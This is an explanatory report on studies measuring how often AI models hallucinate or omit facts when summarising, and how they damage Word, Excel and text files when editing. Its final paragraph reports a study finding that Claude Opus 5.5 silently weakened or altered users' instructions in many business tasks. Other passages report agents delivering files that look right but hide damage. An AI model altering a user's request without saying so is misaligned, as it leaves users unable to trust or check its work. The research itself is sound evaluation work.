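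The human labels are not fully reliable either. The FaithBench annotators often disagreed about benign and questionable cases, and Tamber and colleagues found some clear mistakes among the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reconsidered disputed labels after seeing a model's reasons and the passages it had flagged. This influenced their decisions and changed the share of summaries counted as hallucinated. The model's reasons may have revealed errors that the first annotators had missed, or they may have swayed people towards the model's judgement. In both cases, some of the disagreement between judges and people comes from labels that people would change on review.

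### Long documents and several documents

When Vectara sorted its new articles into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose with length. They were also consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones. The method may explain part of the effect of length. A summary can be up to 20% as long as the original, so longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more statements that could be wrong. The judge also has to search more text, and may flag a correct statement because it missed the supporting passage. A test that asked for summaries of the same length from short and long documents would remove the effect of summary length.

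There is much less evidence about summaries that combine several documents. Some FACTS requests come with a set of reviews instead of a single document, but Cheng and colleagues do not report separate scores for them. The closest results from Tamber and colleagues are for answers based on supplied passages and for descriptions of businesses based on structured data. FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of about 85% on both. These figures measure the judge's accuracy, not how often current models make mistakes when they combine documents.

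Combining documents creates errors that a simple check could miss. Suppose three supplier contracts have notice periods of 30, 60 and 90 days, and a summary gives the first supplier's period as 60 days instead of 30. The number 60 does appear in the contracts, so the judge has to check it against the right one. Similarly, if the minutes of a March meeting set a deadline and the minutes of a May meeting change it, a summary that gives only the March date matches one document but would mislead the reader. To catch this error, the judge would need instructions that cover conflicts between documents and which document is more recent.

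### Why a faithfulness score misses omissions

The judge checks whether the document supports each statement in the summary, but not whether the summary has left anything out. A summary of an annual report can therefore get a perfect score even if it omits the auditor's doubts. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a program could avoid hallucinations entirely by copying some or all of the article.

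Leaving out details can improve a faithfulness score, since each extra detail might be marked as unsupported. FACTS catches the most obvious omissions by failing responses that are too vague. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the response fails because it gives no reasons. A response that gave three of the four reasons but left out the most important one would be much harder to catch.

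Measuring omissions directly requires deciding in advance what a good response must include. Cheng and colleagues do this in another of the FACTS tests, which uses questions about images. People listed the essential facts for each question, and a response passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 did better on contradictions alone, avoiding them in 64.7% of its responses, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% to 59.9%) and came out slightly ahead when both requirements applied, with 46.9% to GPT-5's 44.1%.

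The same method would work for documents, but people would have to write a list for each one, and the right list depends on the reader. An investor needs to know about the auditor's doubts, while a sales manager may need only the revenue by region. Professionals who know what their colleagues need can decide what to include better than a general-purpose judge that sees only the document and a short instruction.

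## Summaries judged by professionals

Several research teams have asked professionals to grade summaries in their field for both omissions and unsupported statements. Most of these studies are small, and the models tested are often a year or two old when the results appear.

Studies in which professionals grade summaries are more informative if the graders do not know who wrote each one, because they may be harsher on a text they know came from a model. The graders should also assess summaries written by people, which show how well the task is normally done. Many studies take only one of these precautions.

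### Three summaries of the same memo

This memo and its summaries are invented:

> We tried the new scheduling software at two of our 14 branches for eight weeks. Overtime at those branches fell by 9%. Staff at one of them reported more mistakes in the rota.

| Type | Summary |
|---|---|
| Faithful | In an eight-week trial at two branches, overtime fell by 9%, but staff at one branch reported more mistakes in the rota. |
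| Overgeneralised | The new scheduling software cuts overtime by 9% but causes more mistakes in the rota. |
| Omitting | In an eight-week trial at two branches, overtime fell by 9%. |

An overgeneralised summary draws a conclusion about more people, places or times than the source covers. The second summary gives the correct figure of 9%, but it presents what happened at two branches as a general effect of the software. The memo doesn't establish that the software was responsible, since overtime may have fallen at all 14 branches. A check that compared only names and numbers would find nothing wrong.

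The third summary is faithful, but a manager who relied on it would decide whether to buy the software for the other 12 branches without knowing about the rota mistakes.

### Conclusions that go beyond the source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models with the source abstracts and articles. Most models drew broader conclusions than the source texts, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested predate mid-2025.

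The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The difference in percentages is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times the human share.

Asking a model for accuracy may make its summaries less accurate. According to PsyPost, the study's suggested remedies include avoiding such prompts and using more conservative model settings. PsyPost also notes that the study tested only a few types of prompt, concentrated on medical research, and used human summaries written by experts.

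Some of these generalisations imitate the way scientists write. A sentence such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" omits how many people benefit and by how much. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A specialist may read it as shorthand for an average effect in certain patients, while someone else may read it as a guarantee. Whether the sentence is an acceptable summary therefore depends partly on who will read it.

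Similar errors occur when models work from news and legal documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools in July and August 2025 on up to 300 documents about the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States. The researchers asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. One researcher then checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

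Twelve responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% (two of 15 responses) for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. With so few responses, NotebookLM's lower rate could be due to chance.

The tools made up several quotations, but most of their errors did not involve invented names or numbers. They made unsupported claims about a document's purpose or audience, and presented opinions as facts. In one case, a senator's opinion that TikTok was dangerous became a statement of fact. Checking names and dates would miss this kind of error, so Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to also check who made each claim.

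The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It tested answers to news questions, not summaries of supplied documents. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They did this in June and July 2025, according to the study's companion guide.

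The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU reports serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 35% if each assistant gave the same number of answers. According to ASIS International, the share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one.

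These rates are weak evidence of how well the assistants would summarise a report that a user gave them. An assistant answering a news question has to find its own sources and can fail by choosing an outdated article or crediting the wrong outlet.

### Hallucinations and omissions in medical notes

Medical researchers have counted errors more closely. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 set-ups on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has a product that writes such notes.

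Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two assigned to each note. They looked for statements in the note that the transcript did not support, and for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
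| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues report that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

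The two percentages are hard to compare because one is a share of the sentences in the notes and the other is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. Much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a note, so the model must have left out more than 3.45% of the relevant sentences.

The 1.47% figure is also an average across good and bad set-ups, not the rate for any single system. One prompt led to 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions in 25 notes, and a rewritten version reduced these to 1 and 10. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, the numbers rose to 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Another set-up produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. However, the researchers refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement, so the best prompts might do less well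 on new consultations.

In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

### Models compared with people

A trial in Australia became a popular example of AI failing at office work. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama2-70B for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services. The model summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. It was prompted to focus on mentions of the regulator, recommendations and references to more regulation, according to a report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

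The regulator's staff also summarised the submissions, and senior staff graded both sets without knowing who had written them. Futurism reported that the model scored 47% and the staff 81%. The report in Language Log mentions five submissions, while FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* gives the number as around 50. The trial lasted about a month and tested a model that is very weak by current standards. The regulator expected future models to do better, according to Information Age.

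Medical results from the same period were mixed. Van Veen and colleagues (2024) adapted models to summarise radiology reports and other clinical records, then compared their summaries with those of medical experts. The models' summaries were as good as the experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies. An earlier version of the study, *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), reports that the models hallucinated less often than the experts. But in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored higher than a model's on correctness, completeness, usefulness and safety.

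Three medical studies from 2026 compared models with people, using graders who weren't told who had written what. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise 292 stays at a Dutch academic hospital. Two clinicians graded each summary alongside the one in the physician's discharge letter.

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o, but to write the single sentence with which emergency physicians introduce a patient's history and complaint. Twenty-one emergency physicians graded the 99 pairs, with one physician grading each pair.

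In the third study, ten headache specialists each answered a clinical question with a short literature review, and three models answered the same questions from abstracts in the PubMed database (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*). Each specialist then graded the answers to five questions other than their own. The best model was a version of Anthropic's Sonnet.

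| Study and model | Scale | Accuracy: model / people | Completeness: model / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues, GPT-4o (medians) | 1–5 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 4.5 / 5.0 |
| Golchini and colleagues, GPT-4o (means) | 1–5 | 4.18 / 3.40 | 3.69 / 3.25 |
| Lozano and colleagues, Sonnet (means) | 1–10 | 9.12 / 9.14 | 8.40 / 8.86 |

GPT-4o's Dutch summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204, which may explain why graders found the model's more concise but less complete. Total scores were equal, but both graders said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine use, compared with 85.3% of the model's. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Among the 20 model summaries with the lowest completeness scores, ten left out the course of the illness and nine left out the plan for managing it.

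Mehri and colleagues report no hallucinations, but the graders did not have access to the full patient records. They could spot an implausible statement or a contradiction, but not a wrong dose that looked plausible.

Golchini and colleagues gave their graders the same hospital notes that the model could use, so the graders could check the model's sentence. This may have put the physicians at a disadvantage, because a physician who had met the patient could include a true detail that was not in the notes, and the grader might mark it as inaccurate. The researchers removed 12 cases in which the two summaries started from different complaints, but smaller differences may remain. Overall preferences were closer than the scores suggest. Graders preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

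The headache specialists' scores did not differ significantly from Sonnet's on any measure, although a study with only ten questions could easily miss a real difference. Graders chose the specialists' answer as their favourite in 26 of 50 evaluations. Although names were hidden, graders identified the human answer 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. Some may therefore have preferred an answer because they recognised it as a colleague's.

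Professionals don't always mark a text down when they know a model wrote it. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026) told ten primary care physicians which reports on 120 Spanish patients came from GPT-4.1. The physicians still gave the model's reports an average of 8.14 out of 10, against 7.30 for the hospital doctors' reports. Some of the researchers worked for the company that helped develop the tool.

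The model's reports scored higher overall but were weaker on allergies, where they tended to use stock phrases that did not make clear whether anyone had checked. That weakness could matter more than the overall score to a doctor about to prescribe penicillin.

Lawyers scored lower than AI tools at summarising documents in Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), which tested four legal tools on seven tasks. The lawyers scored 50.3% and Harvey Assistant scored 72.1%. Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel had the top score, and the other two tools also beat the lawyers, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. But the lawyers scored higher than Harvey at redlining (marking changes to a contract). Vendors could choose which tasks to enter, and one withdrew its product from all the tasks in the report, so the published scores may favour AI.

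*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these comparisons. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarised Chinese fiction, science articles, sets of news reports, recorded academic talks and European Union law. The graders were 167 online workers, not professionals in these fields. The researchers chose them from 787 applicants because their scores on a trial set were close to those of five experts with doctorates. Three graders ranked each set of six summaries without being told that a person had written one of them.

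Graders ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of document. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. This combination is risky at work because a busy reader has little reason to check a text that reads well.

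The original human summaries could have been in the models' training data, so Liu and colleagues also had people write 120 new ones without AI. With these, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew. Asking the models to check and revise their drafts reduced the advantage only slightly. On a smaller sample, the share of comparisons that human summaries won on faithfulness fell from 68% to 64%.

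### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. Llama2-70B's score in Australia is almost no guide to current systems, and even Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026. But two of the 2026 hospital studies used GPT-4o and reached opposite results on completeness, so the task must matter too. An emergency summary needs only the facts relevant to the current complaint, while a discharge summary must cover the whole hospital stay.

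People's advantage over AI also seems to be larger when the source is longer. Liu and colleagues had AI judges grade the summaries as well, and divided the science articles into three groups by length. Human summaries scored 0.18 points higher for informativeness in the shortest group and 0.54 points higher in the longest.

The people in these studies also worked under very different conditions. Golchini and colleagues note that emergency physicians are interrupted 12 or 13 times an hour, and the sentences in their study came from ordinary shifts. The headache specialists had an average of 22 years' experience and had all published literature reviews. The people who wrote new summaries for Liu and colleagues had up to two hours for each one. A model that summarises better than a doctor on shift may still do worse than someone with two hours to write, and most office summaries get far less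 time than that.

Results also depend on what counts as an error. People who summarise science for a general audience often explain terms with facts that aren't in the article. When Liu and colleagues checked the science summaries against the articles alone, the human-written ones scored below the average for the models. When they checked the claims against outside sources, the human-written summaries scored higher. The automatic tests from Vectara and Google use the first, stricter standard.

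The unit of counting can change a result just as much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* notes that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure is Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, and their notes averaged 29 sentences. If the errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. Hagar and colleagues found that Gemini's flawed responses contained four hallucinations each on average.

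An error rate is hard to interpret without a human result for the same task. Harvey's 72.1% would look poor without the lawyers' 50.3% for comparison. The EBU's 45% and Hagar and colleagues' 30% have no human comparison. They show that readers need to check the answers, but not whether a journalist working at the same speed would have made fewer mistakes.

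## Tests of editing documents and spreadsheets

A bad edit damages the document itself, whereas a bad summary leaves the original intact for readers to consult. Colleagues may use the damaged document for months before anyone notices. Whoever edits a file has to make the requested change everywhere it belongs and leave the rest alone.

A person who changes one date in a contract types a few characters and leaves the rest unchanged. A language model can do the same if its harness lets it replace a single phrase. Otherwise it may write out the whole contract again, and then has to predict every word it was supposed to keep. If it copied each token correctly with a probability of 99.99%, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 4,000-token document (about 3,000 words) perfectly only 67% of the time.

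### Edits that should cancel out

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft introduced DELEGATE-52, which tests whether documents stay intact when an AI model makes a long series of edits. It covers 52 fields, including accounting, programming, crystallography and music notation. The documents are text files of about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also receives some irrelevant files, as it might at work.

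Checking an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, which someone has to produce by hand. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each edit with its inverse. In the accounting task, the model first splits a ledger into files, one for each expense category. In a new session, it is asked to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result will match the original.

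The model then makes another edit and its inverse, starting from its previous output. After ten such pairs, or 20 interactions, a program compares the final document with the original. Each field has its own program, which reads the file's content, such as ledger entries, so layout changes do not lower the score.

The researchers tested 19 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final score, 80.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%. These two models and Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of about 25% of the content. Python programs lost much less, below 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from May 2026. Models did worse on recipes and fiction. One likely reason is that developers can automatically check whether a program works, which makes it easier to train models on code.

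### A few large failures

Gemini's score works out to an average of about 98.9% of the content surviving each of 20 interactions, but the losses were uneven. The models returned some documents almost unchanged and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits. The researchers called any drop of at least 10% a critical failure, and these failures caused more than 80% of every model's total loss.

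In the first pair of edits, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a critical failure, but 38.1% had at least one by the end. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13.9% and 55.2%. Someone who tries a model on one or two edits will therefore probably see it work well. The stronger models made about as many small errors as the weaker ones, but had critical failures later and less often.

Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. A bookkeeper can detect missing ledger entries by counting the rows, but the count stays the same if a model alters an amount. If the model puts an expense under the wrong date, the total stays the same too.

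### Long documents, irrelevant files and tools

The researchers varied the conditions to see what made the losses worse. GPT-5.4 had these scores:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Basic harness with tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

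Most of these effects grew with the number of edits. Removing the irrelevant files made almost no difference at first but raised scores by 6 points by the end. The gap in scores between the shortest and longest documents grew from 7 points to more than 31. A test with a short file and a couple of edits would miss most of these effects.

When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%. The decline slowed but did not stop, and the models made new errors on edits they had already done.

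The harness let models run Python code and read and write files. All four models in this comparison did worse with it; GPT-4.1 fell from 49.5% to 40.4%. Microsoft warns that the harness was simplified and does not represent products designed for a particular kind of work.

Models also had more trouble reorganising a whole document, for example by splitting it up or sorting its contents into categories, than changing text in one place.

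### How far the results apply to ordinary work

DELEGATE-52 drew a lot of attention, and in their clarification the researchers describe it as a stress test of how well a document's content survives when nobody checks the work between steps. It does not measure whether the model completed the task or whether a user would be satisfied. Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage through checking and specialised tools, but gives no figures for how much these help.

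The scores could exaggerate the risk in an ordinary office, where few people reorganise the same ledger 20 times without checking it. Some errors may also not lower the score. If a model files a train ticket under meals, for example, merging the files can put the entry back where it was. A model that ignored every instruction and returned the document unchanged would score 100%.

The models tested also date from March 2026 or earlier. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, from 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Models from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, would probably score higher.

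### Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

DELEGATE-52 uses text files, which a model can write directly. A Word document is a compressed folder of files that describe its text, styles, tables and links, and spreadsheets and presentations are built similarly. A spreadsheet cell that displays 450 may contain the number 450 or a formula that adds up a column. Both look the same, but only the formula's result updates when someone changes a number in the column.

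*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The tasks range from a single edit to work that draws on several documents. After each task, a program opens the finished file and checks that it has the right structure (such as working formulas), contains the required text, and keeps intact the parts that should not have changed. A missing file or a timeout also counts as a failure, so not every failure means that the agent damaged a file.

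The researchers ran the same models in several harnesses. DocTools offers a fixed set of document commands, while the others let the model write and run its own programs. In some runs, the model also had "skills", which are written instructions for handling each type of file. The table gives pass rates for four of the 12 models. A dash means the model and harness were incompatible.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-27B |
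|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocTools | 13.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Terminus-2 | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 47.6% |
| Codex, with skills | 67.1% | 66.2% | – | 21.0% |
| Codex, without skills | 64.8% | 63.8% | – | 24.8% |
| Claude Code, with skills | – | – | 51.9% | 42.4% |
| Claude Code, without skills | – | – | 55.2% | 38.6% |

GPT-5.5's pass rate varied by 53 points depending on the harness, while replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex added only one point. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download, came close to GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 but was far behind it in Codex. A company therefore cannot assume that a model will do as well in one product as it did in another. Skills had mixed effects, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes followed them too rigidly.

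These results do not necessarily contradict DELEGATE-52, where models did worse with tools, because the two tests made different comparisons. DELEGATE-52 compared using tools with writing the text directly, which a model cannot do with an Excel file. DocOps compared a narrow set of tools with a general one, and models did better with the general one.

Pass rates fell sharply on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 72.5% of single edits across its harnesses, but only 23.7% of tasks that involved several documents. Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats for single edits, but the lowest for long tasks on one document. Across all models and harnesses, agents passed an average of 5.8% of these long tasks in Excel and 23.3% in PDF. In a spreadsheet, an error in one cell can spread to every formula that uses it, while the pages of a PDF are mostly independent.

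Jiang and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. The most common was accepting a file that looked right without checking how it worked, for example when an agent entered a fixed number where the task required a formula. The second was losing track of the document as a whole, as when an agent left an outdated page in a PDF after moving the others. The third was destructive editing, in which an agent made the requested change but broke part of the file's underlying structure, such as a native PowerPoint table.

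The checking program appears fairly accurate. A doctoral student reviewed 128 of its verdicts and agreed with 122, or 95%. The AI judges in Google's FACTS test agreed with people less often, but they had to decide whether a document supports a sentence, which is harder than checking whether a cell contains a formula. The tasks are artificial. Jiang and colleagues based them on real requests but created compact files for the purpose, and one main reviewer checked them.

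### Correct edits in files that still fail

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) introduces OfficeEditBench, a more recent test with 170 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. It checks separately whether the agent made the requested change and whether it damaged anything else. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions that depend on the number, without changing the source records or the figures for other states and months.

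Wu and Wu tested three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, and froze the results on September 26, 2026. Codex ran a model labelled gpt-6-sol. The table shows how many tasks each product strictly passed.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium (70) | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard (50) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the easy tasks, Codex made all 50 requested changes correctly but failed eight tasks because a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible in each workbook. Wu and Wu point out that this does not make a workbook unusable, and many users would not care. But companies also use hidden sheets for information such as cost prices, and an employee might send a customer such a workbook without noticing that the sheet was now visible.

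In three of the more serious failures on the medium tasks, the part that the user asked about looked right. In the first, WorkBuddy passed a check on the current value of an average but failed a check on whether it would update, apparently because it had replaced the formula with a number. In the second, it changed a rule so that a flight 15 minutes late would count as delayed, but left such a flight marked as on time elsewhere in the document. In the third, it changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

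Each hard task requires changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, using evidence from two or three other files. The spreadsheets have at least 160,000 rows, and some of the documents are over 100 pages long. The agents usually delivered three files that opened. Codex did so in 49 of 50 cases and Doubao in all 50. But no submission passed all the checks on the requested changes, even before counting the checks on the rest of the files. Codex averaged 44 out of 100 on the requested changes.

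Every system scored zero, which could mean that no solution could pass. Wu and Wu confirmed that their checkers accept the reference solutions to all 50 hard tasks, but they acknowledge that the checkers may reject other valid solutions. They found examples among Codex's medium tasks. One checker rejected the exact electricity figure because it differed by 23 megawatt-hours from the rounded figure in the reference solution. Another required a particular Chinese phrase and rejected a note that gave the same information in different words.

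Errors like these matter more when a task has many checks. WorkBuddy's records for the hard tasks contain 1,987 checks, or about 40 per task. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of correct work, and these errors were independent, a flawless submission would pass all 40 checks 45% of the time. At 5%, it would pass them all 13% of the time. Some acceptable work could therefore fail, but this would not explain an average score of 44 out of 100 for the requested changes.

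Nobody has yet reviewed the agents' files to see how many a person would accept. Wu and Wu lack full records of how many attempts each product had, and cannot rule out that some systems had access to the solutions. The 50 hard tasks are variations on only four sets of files. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of which product is best.

### Where the errors come from

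Some of the damage comes from the way agents handle the files. Agents may unpack a Word document, edit the files inside and pack them up again. According to *WordInferBench* (2026), this can go wrong even when the edit is correct, because the software that saves the edited part may rename labels that other parts still refer to. Word may then refuse to open the document or silently discard the changes. Agents that use Word's own commands can avoid this, but they sometimes misunderstand them. One agent that was asked for a plain scatter chart used the code for a scatter chart with lines.

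Results suggest that the strongest newer models now mostly avoid producing broken files. In *WordEval* (2026), a test of Word editing, Claude Opus 5 failed 83 cases but never produced an invalid document. Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted no document in 41.7% of cases, and GPT-5.6 produced a missing or invalid one in 18.4%, though users can at least easily notice these failures.

Of Opus 5's 83 failures, 59 were valid documents that contained errors. In 39% of these, the agent changed the right object but gave it the wrong setting, such as the wrong style of footnote number. Only about five of the 59 were changes in the wrong place or changes nobody had requested. Silent damage elsewhere in the file was therefore a small part of Opus 5's errors, whereas it accounted for all of Codex's failures on the easy tasks in OfficeEditBench. The two tests used different files, checks and models, so it is hard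 to say which result is more typical.

Building a spreadsheet from scratch is still difficult for AI systems, even though there is no existing content to protect. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 expert-written financial modelling tasks in MBABench 2.0, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7.9%.

### Letting ordinary software make the change

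One remedy is to avoid having the model rewrite the parts of a file that should stay the same. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares several ways of changing settings files for computer systems. In the most successful, the model only names the setting and its new value, and an ordinary program finds the right place and replaces the text. This worked in all 83 cases with both models tested.

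When the models rewrote the whole file, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 97.6% of the time, but its results varied between repeated runs in six of the 83 cases. The other model succeeded 2.4% of the time. In a third method, the models listed the old and new lines in a standard format, and another program applied the changes. A strict program rejected nearly all of these lists. A more lenient one accepted more of them but applied 14% to 20% incorrectly without reporting an error. That is worse for a system that runs unattended, because a rejected edit leaves the file unchanged.

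The best method's one known weakness was in handling settings files that refer to a value defined elsewhere. In those cases, the program changed the wrong line when it should have refused to make the edit. The method also depends on the model choosing the right setting and value, which the program cannot check.

### Comparing the new file with the original

Another safeguard is to compare the edited file with the original, which would have revealed the hidden worksheets. The comparison has to allow for changes that the software makes by itself. In *EditPPT* (2026), researchers opened and saved 28 presentations without editing them. In a typical presentation, LibreOffice changed 4.5% of the shapes, and Google Slides changed 19.4% in the 19 presentations it could handle. Testers should therefore save the original in the same program first and compare the edited version with that copy, so that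 they don't blame the agent for the software's changes.

Comparing a file before and after an agent edits it shows only what has changed. A reviewer who read the list of changes would see that a payment condition had disappeared from a contract, but the list would not include a late flight still marked as on time, because that line is the same in both versions. To find changes the agent missed, a reviewer has to know which other parts of the file depend on the edit.

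### Setting limits before the edit

Comparison is harder when several people work on a file at once. Suppose an agent reads a paper to change its title, and a co-author rewrites a section before the agent saves. If the agent saves the copy it first read, changing only the title, it overwrites the co-author's work. The title is correct and the file opens normally, so nothing alerts either of them to the loss.

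*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an "edit contract", which records which version of the document the agent started from, which files and how many lines it may change, and which passages must stay word for word the same. For the title change, the contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels.

A model drafts the contract from the user's instruction, and a second model can review it. An ordinary program then produces the contract's final version. The agent prepares its edit separately from the live document, and the program checks the edit against the contract. The program does not save the edit if it exceeds the contract's limits or if someone has changed the document since the check. The agent cannot loosen the contract once it has prepared an edit.

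In their larger test, the researchers used 30 tasks in LaTeX, a format for scientific papers. They introduced faults, such as removing a protected passage, to see whether the faults would end up in the saved document. They tried each method 180 times, although one result for whole-file rewriting is missing.

| Method | Successful edits | Faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 4% | 0 |
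| Replace an exact piece of text | 26% | 132 |
| Replace text only if the content still matches | 32% | 120 |
| Merge changes with Git | 29% | 123 |
| Contract drafted by one model | 89% | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 84% | 0 |

Git, the standard tool programmers use to combine changes by several people, succeeded in all 36 attempts in which the only problem was that someone else had changed the document. It succeeded in only 17 of the other 144, because it checks whether two sets of changes overlap and has no information about what the user allowed.

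Targeted edits, which worked well for settings files, did badly here without a contract, partly because the researchers introduced faults after the agent had prepared its edit. A precise replacement does nothing to prevent such faults. The value of the second model is less clear. In a smaller test, its review made more contracts match what the task required, but agents succeeded in 46 of 48 attempts with or without it.

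Chen, Yu and colleagues tested only small models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and short edits. The zeros in the table cover only faults the researchers introduced, so a contract might still let through damage nobody thought to forbid. A contract's limits can also be too tight. With contracts the researchers wrote by hand, agents succeeded in 44 of 48 attempts, and in one of the failures the agent dropped its edit after detecting a fault.

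An edit can also stay within its limits and still be wrong. In one case, an agent had to change a heading but instead changed the same phrase in a comment, and the program accepted the edit because it broke no rule. Such limits also don't control the wording of passages the agent is allowed to write. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the user's instructions in 42.8% of 145 business tasks.

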